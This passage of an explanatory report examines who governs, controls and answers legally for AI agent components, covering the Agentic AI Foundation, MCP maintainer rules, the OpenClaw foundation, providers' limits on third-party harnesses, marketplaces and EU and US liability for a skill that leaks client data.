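| Associate (approved nonprofits, universities and government bodies) | Free | No seat and no vote |

All eight Platinum places belong to the founding members: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Another company could not buy a guaranteed seat, even by offering more money.

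In *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (2026), board chair David Nalley of AWS reported that Zhong Wu of Shopify had joined the board in January to represent the Gold members. By late February, there were at least 36 Gold members. At list prices, they would together pay about $7.2 million, while the eight Platinum members would pay $2.8 million and hold eight times as many board seats.

The Agentic AI Foundation's board sets its strategy and budget and has the final say on new projects. A Technical Committee, with one representative from each Platinum member, reviews each proposal first. According to the foundation's page on proposals, a project needs votes from more than half the committee, or five of the eight representatives. The contributor does not have to be a foundation member and does not get a board seat in return.

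The Platinum companies therefore dominate both stages, but none of them can decide the committee's vote alone. They have also admitted projects from organisations without Platinum seats. Of the four projects admitted in October, one came from Alibaba and another from Hugging Face.

### What the MCP project decides for itself

The foundation provides infrastructure and publicity, while each project's own team still does the technical work, such as writing the protocol. In the MCP project, Maintainers look after particular areas, such as the software kits that developers use, and Core Maintainers vote on changes to the specification. Lead Maintainers can veto any decision and can appoint or remove Core Maintainers.

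Companies have no reserved seats in this hierarchy. Each role belongs to a person, who keeps it after changing jobs, and Maintainers must put the project's interests ahead of their employer's. The Lead Maintainers, currently Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, hold their role for life.

Only Lead Maintainers can propose amendments to MCP's governance rules. An amendment then needs approval from LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company that houses MCP, and from two-thirds of the Core Maintainers. Soria Parra wrote and sponsored this rule himself in *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures* (2025), which he submitted four days before the foundation's launch. He considered letting any maintainer propose amendments but thought this could make governance unstable. When a Lead Maintainer leaves, any remaining Lead Maintainer chooses the successor. Soria Parra rejected elections for this role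 because they might be slow and disruptive.

Ordinary developers can report problems with the Model Context Protocol and join discussions, but under the project's current rules on roles, only Members can open a pull request (a formal request to change files) on the specification. Membership requires two to three months of contributions, at least one of which the project has accepted. It also requires sponsorship by one Core or Lead Maintainer, or by two other Members or Maintainers from different organisations.

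### How one change entered the protocol

The version of MCP published on 28 July 2026 changed how agents and servers keep track of their exchanges. Previously, they began with a handshake, which could open a session that the server had to store. This complicated services that ran on many computers, because each request had to reach a machine with access to the session. Now every request includes all the information the server needs to handle it.

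*Make MCP Stateless* (2025), by Jonathan Hefner and Mark Roth, proposed removing the protocol's handshake. They dated the proposal 18 June, six weeks before the project announced its formal process for proposals. Kurtis Van Gent, a Core Maintainer who works at Google Cloud, sponsored the proposal. Hefner and Roth rejected an optional handshake because every client and server would have had to support two methods. They had also planned commands for creating and deleting sessions, but the Core Maintainers decided to remove sessions from the protocol.

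Peter Alexander, another Core Maintainer, wrote and sponsored the proposal to remove sessions from MCP, *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (2026). His main complaint was that a session meant different things in different products. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop programs kept a single session until the user closed the program. A shopping server that tied a basket to the session could therefore lose the basket between two calls, or share it between unrelated conversations. Under the proposal, the server gives each basket an identifier, and the agent sends it back with each later request.

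Alexander expected people to object that a model might garble or lose these identifiers, and replied that models already handle file paths and web addresses reliably. To the objection that a stranger might find an identifier in a chat log and use it, Alexander replied that servers should check who is making a request instead of trusting anyone who has the identifier.

The change also helps component review a little. Servers may no longer add tools as a side effect of an earlier call, so the tools a user sees at the start are a somewhat better guide to those the agent will have later. But a server's tool list can still change over time, and a malicious server can ignore the rule.

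The table shows who had formal power over the two proposals.

| Formal role | Person or group | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the handshake proposal | Hefner and Roth | Not given in the proposal |
| Sponsored it | Van Gent | Google Cloud |
| Wrote and sponsored the session proposal | Alexander | Probably Anthropic |
| Could reject either by vote | Core Maintainers | Several companies |
| Could veto either alone | Each Lead Maintainer | Anthropic, in Soria Parra's case |

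The project doesn't list its leaders' employers, so outsiders have to work them out. Alexander's GitHub username ends in "-ant", as Soria Parra's does, which suggests that Alexander works at Anthropic too. Among the other current Core Maintainers, Paul Carleton works at Anthropic and Nick Cooper works at OpenAI.

Under the rules, the foundation's board had no vote on either proposal. Model Context Protocol (2026) published the new version with endorsements from AWS, Google, Microsoft and others. Companies that disliked the change could not have vetoed it, but their servers could keep supporting the old handshake for older clients.

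### The case for neutral ground

The foundation's supporters argue that companies and developers will invest in a shared protocol only if they trust that no competitor controls it. Manik Surtani, the foundation's chief technology officer, said its job is to provide shared standards "with no single company controlling the outcome". Swami Sivasubramanian of AWS said at the launch that vendor-neutral governance would let developers "invest confidently" in MCP.

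Nalley's main example is MCP Apps, an extension that lets servers show charts, forms and other interactive displays in a conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together, and ChatGPT, Claude, goose and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code all support it. Nalley credits neutral governance for making this collaboration possible. Neutral governance may have helped, but OpenAI had adopted MCP while Anthropic still owned it. The extension came out on 26 January 2026, seven weeks after the foundation's launch, so the companies had probably begun some of the work before the launch.

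In *Catch Them Early* (2026), Surtani argues for bringing projects under neutral governance while they are young. He writes that shared rules are easy to set up before a project has grown, but that imposing them later leads to conflict. The foundation has therefore added an entry stage called Sandbox, which requires a working implementation and an active maintainer.

To advance from Sandbox, a project must have code contributions from at least two organisations over six months, and two unaffiliated organisations must use it in production. This is a modest check that a project does not depend on one company. If a project has not applied to advance within twelve months, the Technical Committee discusses archiving it. Surtani promised to publish yearly counts of projects accepted, promoted and archived, which would let outsiders see whether the foundation enforces the rule.

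### The foreclosure argument

Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) argue in *Agentic AI* that an organisation can welcome comments from everyone while a few companies keep the authority. They worry about what they call depoliticisation, in which companies build an answer to a political question, such as whose interests an agent should serve, into a technical standard. People then find it hard to see that anyone made a choice, and they have to prove that there was one before they can contest it.

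The researchers draw this pattern from four older technologies, starting with ad blockers. Volunteers once maintained public lists of what to block, and anyone who disagreed could copy a list and change it. In 2019 Google announced a new design for Chrome extensions that limited the filtering rules they could apply. The lists remained available, but Chrome could no longer run them in full. Firefox kept the old design, so Chrome users had to switch browsers to avoid the limits. Developers still disagree about how much the change reduced blocking in practice.

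Spam filtering improved while public control of it declined. Volunteers used to run lists of suspected spammers under fairly open rules, and senders could challenge a listing. Large email providers later replaced these lists with private systems trained on their own data. Users got less spam, but senders lost most of their ways to find out why a message had not arrived. Gamba and colleagues concede that they can't tell from their cases whether better filtering required this loss.

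In one of their other two cases, social media and shopping platforms controlled their recommendation systems from the start, so outsiders never had a working alternative to defend. In the other, automated investment advisers came under existing financial law. The US Securities and Exchange Commission must take public comments on its rules, and people can challenge them in court. Even so, the commission withdrew a proposed rule on conflicts of interest in 2025 after the industry opposed it.

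Gamba and colleagues conclude from these cases that, to keep challenging such decisions, people need a way to see what the technology does even if the company doesn't cooperate, somewhere to run an alternative, and a formal way to contest the rules.

MCP meets these conditions only partly. Its technical discussions are public, and anyone can run their own client or server. But most people use agents hosted by companies that decide which servers the agents may call. The foundation gives user groups no formal standing, and people cannot appeal a change to the specification on the ground that it harmed them. Gamba and colleagues point out that other internet standards bodies make stronger commitments. The World Wide Web Consortium, for example, ranks users' interests above those of website authors and browser makers.

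They also worry about how quickly MCP's governance formed. The best-known ad-blocking list ran for five years before an industry programme began to define acceptable advertising, and volunteer spam lists ran for eight years before a closed industry forum formed. MCP had a foundation dominated by large companies about a year after its release. European technical standards for agents are not due until 2027 and may have to work around choices the protocol's makers have already made.

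### Testing both accounts against the rules

Gamba and colleagues' point about representation is well supported. Organisations such as Mozilla and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology joined as Associates, so they can take part in discussions but have no vote. A public-interest body could join as a Gold member, as the Gates Foundation did, and help fill the shared board seat, but few consumer groups could afford the $200,000.

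Under the MCP project's rules, decisions on the specification belong to its Core Maintainers, who do not get their positions through their employers' dues. The project abolished sessions through this process. The researchers are less convincing on this point when they write that anyone can comment on proposed changes but that "the outcomes are decided by membership tier", though that fairly describes how the foundation admits projects.

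Under these rules, either Lead Maintainer can still block a change that every other maintainer wants, so the worry about unequal power remains. Surtani's claim that no single company controls the outcome is therefore stronger for the foundation, where eight companies have equal seats on the Technical Committee, than for MCP itself. Soria Parra's veto belongs to him personally, and Anthropic could not pass it to another employee if he left, but while he works there, Anthropic employs someone who can stop any change to the protocol.

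Surtani's September essay does not mention the Michigan paper, but it offers an answer to the worry about speed. He sees early governance as a way to stop a founding company from entrenching itself, whereas Gamba and colleagues fear that large companies will entrench themselves together. Both can be right, because moving MCP to the foundation gave Anthropic's competitors a more secure role in the protocol's future but did not give users one.

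Four historical cases, all mainly American or European, cannot show that agents will follow the same path. Gamba and colleagues themselves warn that giving users more power can be dangerous, because some would use it to harm others. Google defended Chrome's new extension design partly on security grounds, since the old one had given malicious extensions broad access too. A future MCP rule that restricted what servers could do might likewise both protect users from malicious components and reduce their choices.

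Governance documents state who may vote, veto or appoint, but they don't show how often people hold back a proposal because they expect a Lead Maintainer to object, or whether employees vote as their employers would like. Companies can also gain influence by paying engineers to spend more time on the protocol than volunteers can. Records of individual decisions may also be incomplete. The final text of *Make MCP Stateless* still contains a question that Hefner and Roth say "deserves broader discussion" before the proposal becomes final.

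Researchers could investigate some of this because the project requires its maintainers to record decisions and the discussions behind them on a public chat server. They could identify who employed the people who wrote accepted and rejected proposals, and look for cases where the Core Maintainers adopted a change that Anthropic's staff had opposed. Several such cases would be better evidence of neutrality than the foundation's growing membership.

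## Who can change, block or withdraw a component, and who answers for it

The Agentic AI Foundation can change the skill format but has no power over individual skills. Several other parties share that power, and the law often holds someone else responsible when a skill causes harm.

Suppose a small accountancy firm in the European Union runs OpenClaw on its own computer and pays per request for one of Anthropic's Claude models. The firm has installed a free PDF skill like the one described earlier, written by a hobbyist who keeps the source on GitHub and publishes the skill on ClawHub.

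| Party | What it can change or stop | What it can see | What the firm can do if it objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Later versions and the listing | Nothing, unless the skill contacts a server | Keep its copy and correct it |
| GitHub, the code host | Access to the public source | Visits and downloads | Store the source elsewhere |
| ClawHub, the registry | The listing and new downloads | Downloads, user reports and scan results | Install from its own copy |
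| OpenClaw, the harness | How later versions load and restrict skills | Whatever the program reports back | Keep an old version or modify the code |
| Anthropic, the model provider | Prices, access and how its models respond | The text that OpenClaw sends to the model | Use another model |
| The firm | Everything on its own computer | Its files and whatever logs it keeps | Remove the skill |

The publisher, GitHub and ClawHub can all stop new installations, but none of them can delete a self-contained skill from the firm's computer. OpenClaw's developers have more influence over installed copies, because an update to the harness can change what every skill may do. The firm could refuse the update, but it would also miss security fixes.

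Anthropic receives the skill's instructions and the text of any document the model reads, but not ordinarily the code in fill_form.py, which runs on the firm's computer. Anthropic cannot edit the skill, but a new model might refuse to follow its instructions. If Anthropic closed the firm's account, the agent would stop working until the firm connected another model.

If the firm used Claude Code instead, Anthropic would control both the harness and the model. Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) shows that users may not know what a harness reports back. A researcher who inspected his own installation found a hidden channel that encoded information about where the user's traffic was going, which Anthropic called an experiment. Outsiders can therefore examine a closed program to some extent, but only after its maker has shipped it.

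The firm's best protection is to keep its own copy of the skill. A private folder is enough for a few skills, but a large organisation could run a registry like ClawHub for its staff, since ClawHub's code is public. The firm can correct its copy for its own use, but the skill's licence determines whether it may publish the corrected version. Keeping a copy would not help with a remote MCP server, which stays under its operator's control.

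### The power to choose which tool an agent uses

Copying a skill protects users from losing it, but its publisher can still lose users. *Going Headless?* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) argues that open protocols leave power with the "orchestrator", the company whose agent receives a user's request and decides which tools to call. The paper discusses companies that sell specialised AI products for fields such as accounting and law. Some investors urge these companies to "go headless", that is, to give up their own interface and offer their expertise as a service that agents can call.

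If the PDF skill's author started a company that fills in tax forms and connects to agents through MCP, an orchestrator could harm it in three ways. It could build form-filling into its own agent, a move economists call envelopment. It could leave the service connected but have the agent try a different tool first. Over time, it could also learn from the traffic which forms people need and where the service fails, and use this to build a replacement.

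The orchestrator could do any of this without breaking the protocol or signing a contract with the company. MCP standardises how an agent connects to a tool, not which tool it chooses. Hydari and Muzaffar write that the economic position may not be portable even though the interface is.

Contracts limit the third mechanism, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer business terms that exclude customers' data from model training by default. But an orchestrator can still record which tools its agent calls and which results users reject, and outsiders would struggle to check how it uses those records.

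Hydari and Muzaffar advise specialised firms to let agents call tasks that are easy to check, such as extracting data from an invoice. They also advise these firms to support several orchestrators and to keep control of work that someone must answer for, such as the evidence and signature behind an audit. Hydari and Muzaffar explain how an orchestrator could use its position, but they do not measure how often any orchestrator has done so.

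### Switching and self-hosting

The best reply is that the orchestrator has this power only while users stay with it. The accountancy firm runs its own harness, so no outside company decides which PDF tool its agent tries first. The firm can give the same SKILL.md file to Codex or Gemini CLI, or connect OpenClaw to a different model. If it runs an open-weight model on its own hardware, no model provider can raise the price or close its account.

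Switching between coding agents has also become slightly easier. Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar announced that from 18 September Claude Code would read a project's AGENTS.md file if there was no CLAUDE.md, the file it had used until then (quoted in Willison, 2026). A team with an AGENTS.md written for another coding agent can therefore try Claude Code without rewriting the file.

A skill moved to a new harness may work less well, as the SkillsBench experiments showed, and plugins that rely on one harness's hooks have to be rewritten to work with another. Running a capable model locally also requires expensive hardware and someone to maintain it.

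Self-hosting can also add to what Hydari and Muzaffar call rule debt, the future work an organisation creates when it moves its rules out of managed systems and into prompts and agent instructions. If the accountancy firm edits its PDF skill to list the forms that need a partner's approval, the skill becomes an informal policy document. Whenever the policy changes, someone has to find and update every copy.

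The platform-power argument is therefore strongest for people who use a company-hosted agent and for publishers who need to reach them. It is much weaker for an organisation that has its own harness and its own copies of skills. Most consumers are unlikely to set up either.

### OpenClaw after its founder joined OpenAI

OpenClaw is a good test of whether an open harness can stay independent. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, announced on 14 February 2026 that he was joining OpenAI. He wrote that he could have turned OpenClaw into a large company but preferred to build, and that joining OpenAI was the fastest way to bring agents to everyone. He promised to move the project to a foundation where it would "stay open and independent".

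In *How Long Will Your Claw Be Open?*, Battelle (2026) recalled his earlier warning that agents for tasks such as booking travel or negotiating bills would not work if they depended on the business models of big technology companies.

The OpenClaw Foundation launched in July as an American non-profit. OpenClaw says the foundation exists to keep the software open and independent under the MIT licence, an open licence like MCP's. The foundation has hired full-time staff and wants to be "the Switzerland of AI", where every laboratory's models can connect. The investor Dave Morin is its chairperson, according to AI Engineer, and the University of Michigan is its largest donor.

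OpenAI still has considerable influence. It is a major donor, pays for some of the project's model use, and has set up an internal team under Steinberger to work on shared improvements. The launch announcement also says that "Peter keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones," and describes no procedure for overruling him. An OpenAI employee therefore leads the technical work on a harness that also runs competitors' models.

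Tencent also employs full-time maintainers who work on security and on ClawHub, and Red Hat employs a core maintainer. Red Hat became a sponsor in September, as Watt (2026) announced in *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*. Both companies' engineers would probably notice if OpenClaw began to favour OpenAI's models, but noticing would not in itself give them a vote.

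Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, was much harsher before the foundation existed. Ruan used the work of the sociologist Talcott Parsons to derive 64 functions that a society of agents should have, and found evidence for at most 19 percent of them around OpenClaw. Ruan concluded that the project had technical infrastructure but "almost no active governance". The percentage depends on accepting Parsons's theory as a checklist for software, and a project could work well without many of the 64 functions. But the basic criticism was fair at the time, and the foundation has so far made more progress on money and staff than on decision-making.

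The licence is a firmer protection than any promise, because others could continue from the last open version if OpenAI or the foundation changed course. However, a fork of OpenClaw would face the same adoption problem as a fork of MCP.

### Limits on third-party harnesses

Model providers have used their power over OpenClaw more openly than OpenAI has. The 2026 disputes were about subscriptions, which give users a large usage allowance for a fixed monthly price. Developers had found ways to use these allowances in third-party harnesses.

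Anthropic acted first, in January, by blocking other tools that identified themselves to its servers as Claude Code. Shihipar said the company had "tightened our safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness", according to VentureBeat. He admitted that automatic filters had also banned some users by mistake, and said Anthropic was restoring their accounts. *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown* quotes a critic known as DHH, who called the block "a paranoid attempt to force devs into Claude Code".

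In mid-February, Google restricted some subscribers for using OpenClaw through Antigravity, its coding product. VentureBeat quotes Google as saying that "malicious usage" had badly slowed the service and that the company had limited capacity. Google seems to have used "malicious" to mean little more than a breach of the product's terms. In *Antigravity service disabled*, Wilson0910, a customer paying $249.99 a month, wrote that they had not known about the rule.

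On 27 February, Google restored access for everyone it had restricted, but it kept the rule. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Google's guidance now explicitly forbids using OpenClaw, OpenCode and Claude Code with an Antigravity login. People who want to use these tools with Google's models have to pay for access through an API key.

On 4 April, Anthropic stopped letting Claude subscribers use their normal allowance in OpenClaw, though they could still use an API key or pay separately for "extra usage". The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, as saying that the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" and that Anthropic was giving priority to customers of its own products and API.

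The Next Web says that one OpenClaw agent could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of API access in a day, which can hardly be typical. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead*, an author who calls himself a demanding user puts his own costs after the change at $25 to $50 a day, or $750 to $1,500 a month. That is roughly four to eight times the $200 price of a Max subscription. Even if the highest estimate is far too high, Anthropic was evidently losing money on some users, or at least forgoing a lot of it.

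Steinberger saw a different motive, saying Anthropic had copied popular features into its own closed harness and then decided to "lock out open source". He and Morin had asked Anthropic to soften the change but, by their account, got only a week's delay. Steinberger was not a neutral critic, since by then he was working for Anthropic's main competitor. But the restriction came within weeks of his move, and the timing made people suspicious.

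The evidence fits both explanations. Google imposed a similar limit for a similar stated reason, and Anthropic continued to sell OpenClaw users access through its API, which it probably wouldn't have done if it only wanted to shut them out. But Claude Code also runs long tasks, and Anthropic kept it in the flat-rate plans. Whatever the motive, the change made Anthropic's models much cheaper to use through its own harness than through an independent one.

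Anthropic has since changed its position. According to its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), the company paused a planned change on 15 June, so third-party apps still drew on subscribers' normal limits. But three weeks later Junaid (2026), in *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps*, reported that Pi, an independent harness, used his paid extra usage instead. The two statements may concern different kinds of software. Since 7 October, Anthropic's Max, Ultra and Team plans have also included monthly API credits, which should reduce the cost of using an independent harness.

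Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* page sets stricter limits for developers, who may not offer Claude.ai login in their own applications or collect users' login details. A company that includes Claude Code in its product may not modify the program, and Anthropic may enforce its login rules without notice. The ban on collecting login details also helps security, since a harness that stores them could leak them.

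In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) consider who should decide whether an agent may act inside a person's account on a website. The situation is similar when a subscriber uses a paid plan through OpenClaw. If the platform can refuse any agent, users and developers will invest less in tools that it could block the next day. If users can let any agent in, developers have too little reason to prevent overload and other harm to third parties.

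They propose certification as a compromise. A platform would have to accept an agent that met set standards for security, user consent and request rates, but could still refuse others. Their simulations favour this arrangement, though they chose the parameter values to illustrate the model rather than estimating them from a real dispute. Certification would not fully settle the argument over OpenClaw, because Anthropic could reply that a flat-rate plan never included round-the-clock use by an agent, so the subscriber had no such right to delegate.

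With these measures, the providers changed the price of running skills in a particular harness, but they did not remove a skill from anyone's computer. An accountancy firm that already paid through the API would not have noticed any change.

### Vendors' marketplaces

A publisher who relies on a vendor's marketplace is more exposed, because the vendor decides which products to admit and on what terms. For example, approval by OpenAI's ChatGPT plugin store did not guarantee that a publisher could stay. Hydari and Muzaffar point out that OpenAI later ended the plugin programme on its own authority, and with it the plugin from the software company Wolfram that it had featured in 2023.

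A more recent example is payments inside ChatGPT, which OpenAI introduced in 2025 with a small fee for the merchant. OpenAI's developer material now recommends an outside checkout for most apps and limits payment inside ChatGPT to selected partners and tests. This restriction may have good reasons, such as preventing fraud, but it means a small shop cannot offer the same convenience as a selected partner, however good its app is.

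Anthropic runs a marketplace where businesses can buy software built on Claude. Anthropic takes no commission, but The Next Web describes the marketplace as part of an effort to control the relationship with customers. A marketplace that charges no commission can still give a vendor power if customers rarely look elsewhere.

An ordinary skill would remain usable if any of these marketplaces closed, because its files work elsewhere. But its publisher might lose most of their audience, as *Going Headless?* predicts.

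### Whether organisations know what their agents use

A deployer can control only the components it knows it has installed. There is little good evidence on how many organisations know this. SailPoint, which sells access-management software, commissioned a survey of 353 IT professionals for *AI agents: The new attack surface* (2025). The survey found that 82 percent of their organisations used AI agents, but only 44 percent had policies to secure them.

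SailPoint benefits if companies worry about agents, and respondents may have disagreed about what counts as one. The survey also took place before Anthropic introduced skills, so it cannot show how many organisations keep a list of the skills they use or restrict who may install them. A better survey would ask security teams for such a list and compare it with the skills installed on their organisation's computers.

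An organisation with a complete list of components may still be unable to control all of them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes settings by how far the organisations behind the agents share common rules. A company that runs every agent in a system can change or stop any of them. When its agents deal with those of suppliers and customers, it depends on agreed rules. On the open internet, there may be nobody to enforce any rules. The accountancy firm, for example, can remove its own PDF skill, but it has no control over the skills of a client's agent that sends it documents.

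### Legal responsibility in the European Union

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, places most duties on manufacturers. These are people or companies, including software sellers, that market a product under their own name. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027, including the duty to take care that third-party components, including free ones, do not make the product insecure.

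The Act covers free and open-source software only if someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity, so the hobbyist who wrote the PDF skill has no duties as a manufacturer. A publisher who makes money from a free skill, for example through hidden commissions like those in money-radar, might have such duties. The Act's preamble also says that merely hosting software in an open repository does not count as putting it on the market, which helps GitHub and ClawHub.

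The Act places lighter duties on open-source stewards, which are organisations (not individuals) that give lasting support to free software intended for commercial use. The OpenClaw Foundation probably fits this description, since companies such as Microsoft build products on its code. From December 2027, stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report certain flaws and incidents, but they do not face fines.

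It is less clear how the Act treats a skill that contains only a SKILL.md file. The Act defines software as consisting of "computer code", and instructions in plain English may not qualify, even though an agent can carry them out like a program. A company that sold a complete agent that includes the skill would struggle to use this argument, because the agent as a whole is clearly software.

The EU AI Act matters mainly when an agent does something the law classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. Filling in tax forms would not normally be high-risk. But if the accountancy firm set up its agent to read CVs with the PDF skill and rank the candidates, it could become the provider of a high-risk system.

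Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers, so that it gets the information and technical help it needs. Suppliers who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models. The hobbyist therefore would not have to sign an agreement or help the firm comply. The firm would still have to meet its own duties, and might have to inspect the skill itself or stop using it.

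These high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them. Under the proposal, the duties for uses such as hiring would start no later than December 2027.

### If the PDF skill leaks clients' data

If the skill sends clients' tax documents to a stranger, the accountancy firm would have to answer first, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation places the main responsibility on whoever decides why and how personal data is used. The firm usually has 72 hours after learning of the leak to tell the data protection authority, and must also tell the clients if the risk to them is high. Clients can claim compensation unless the firm proves that it was not in any way responsible, which would be hard if it had installed an unknown developer's skill without reading it.

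| Party | Likely position after the leak |
|---|---|
| Accountancy firm | Must report the leak and may owe clients compensation |
| Publisher | Few duties for an honest mistake, but liable for deliberate theft |
| GitHub and ClawHub | Generally protected until they know about illegal content, then must act quickly |
| OpenClaw Foundation | A steward's duties from December 2027, without fines |
| Anthropic | Answers for failures in its own service, but not ordinarily for the skill |

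The firm could try to recover its losses from the publisher, but an open-source licence such as MIT disclaims liability as far as the law allows, and a hobbyist publisher probably has little money. The disclaimer would not excuse a publisher who planted the leak on purpose, but police and lawyers would first have to identify the person behind the account.

If the EU's Digital Services Act covers GitHub and ClawHub, their protection from liability under it depends on what they know about the files they host. Omnicogg stayed on ClawHub for two months after JFrog reported it publicly. Because a host does not have to search for every illegal file itself, the legal question would have been whether anyone had notified ClawHub clearly enough.

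New EU product liability rules let people claim for damage from defective software without proving that its maker was careless. The rules apply to software that comes onto the market after 9 December 2026. They will help little with open-source agent skills and tools, because they exclude free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity and do not count a breach of privacy alone as damage.

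If a company instead sells the firm a finished agent with the skill already installed, that company would be the manufacturer, and from December 2027 it would have to show that it took care in choosing the skill. The firm would also have a contract and a solvent business to claim against. This is a good reason for a small firm to buy an agent with its components included, even if free components are just as safe.

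### Standards work in the United States

The United States has no federal law that divides responsibility for agent components in this way. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on voluntary standards instead. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure AI agents, and in February it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. Another part of NIST is studying how to identify agents and control what they may access.

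Standards of this kind could eventually affect liability, because courts and customers may use them to judge whether a company took reasonable care. Ruan considers the initiative one of several useful frameworks, but says they still leave gaps between them when agents from many owners interact online.

A leak would have much the same immediate result for an American accountancy firm as for the European one. Every state requires businesses to notify people after certain data breaches, and the clients would most likely sue the firm they had hired.
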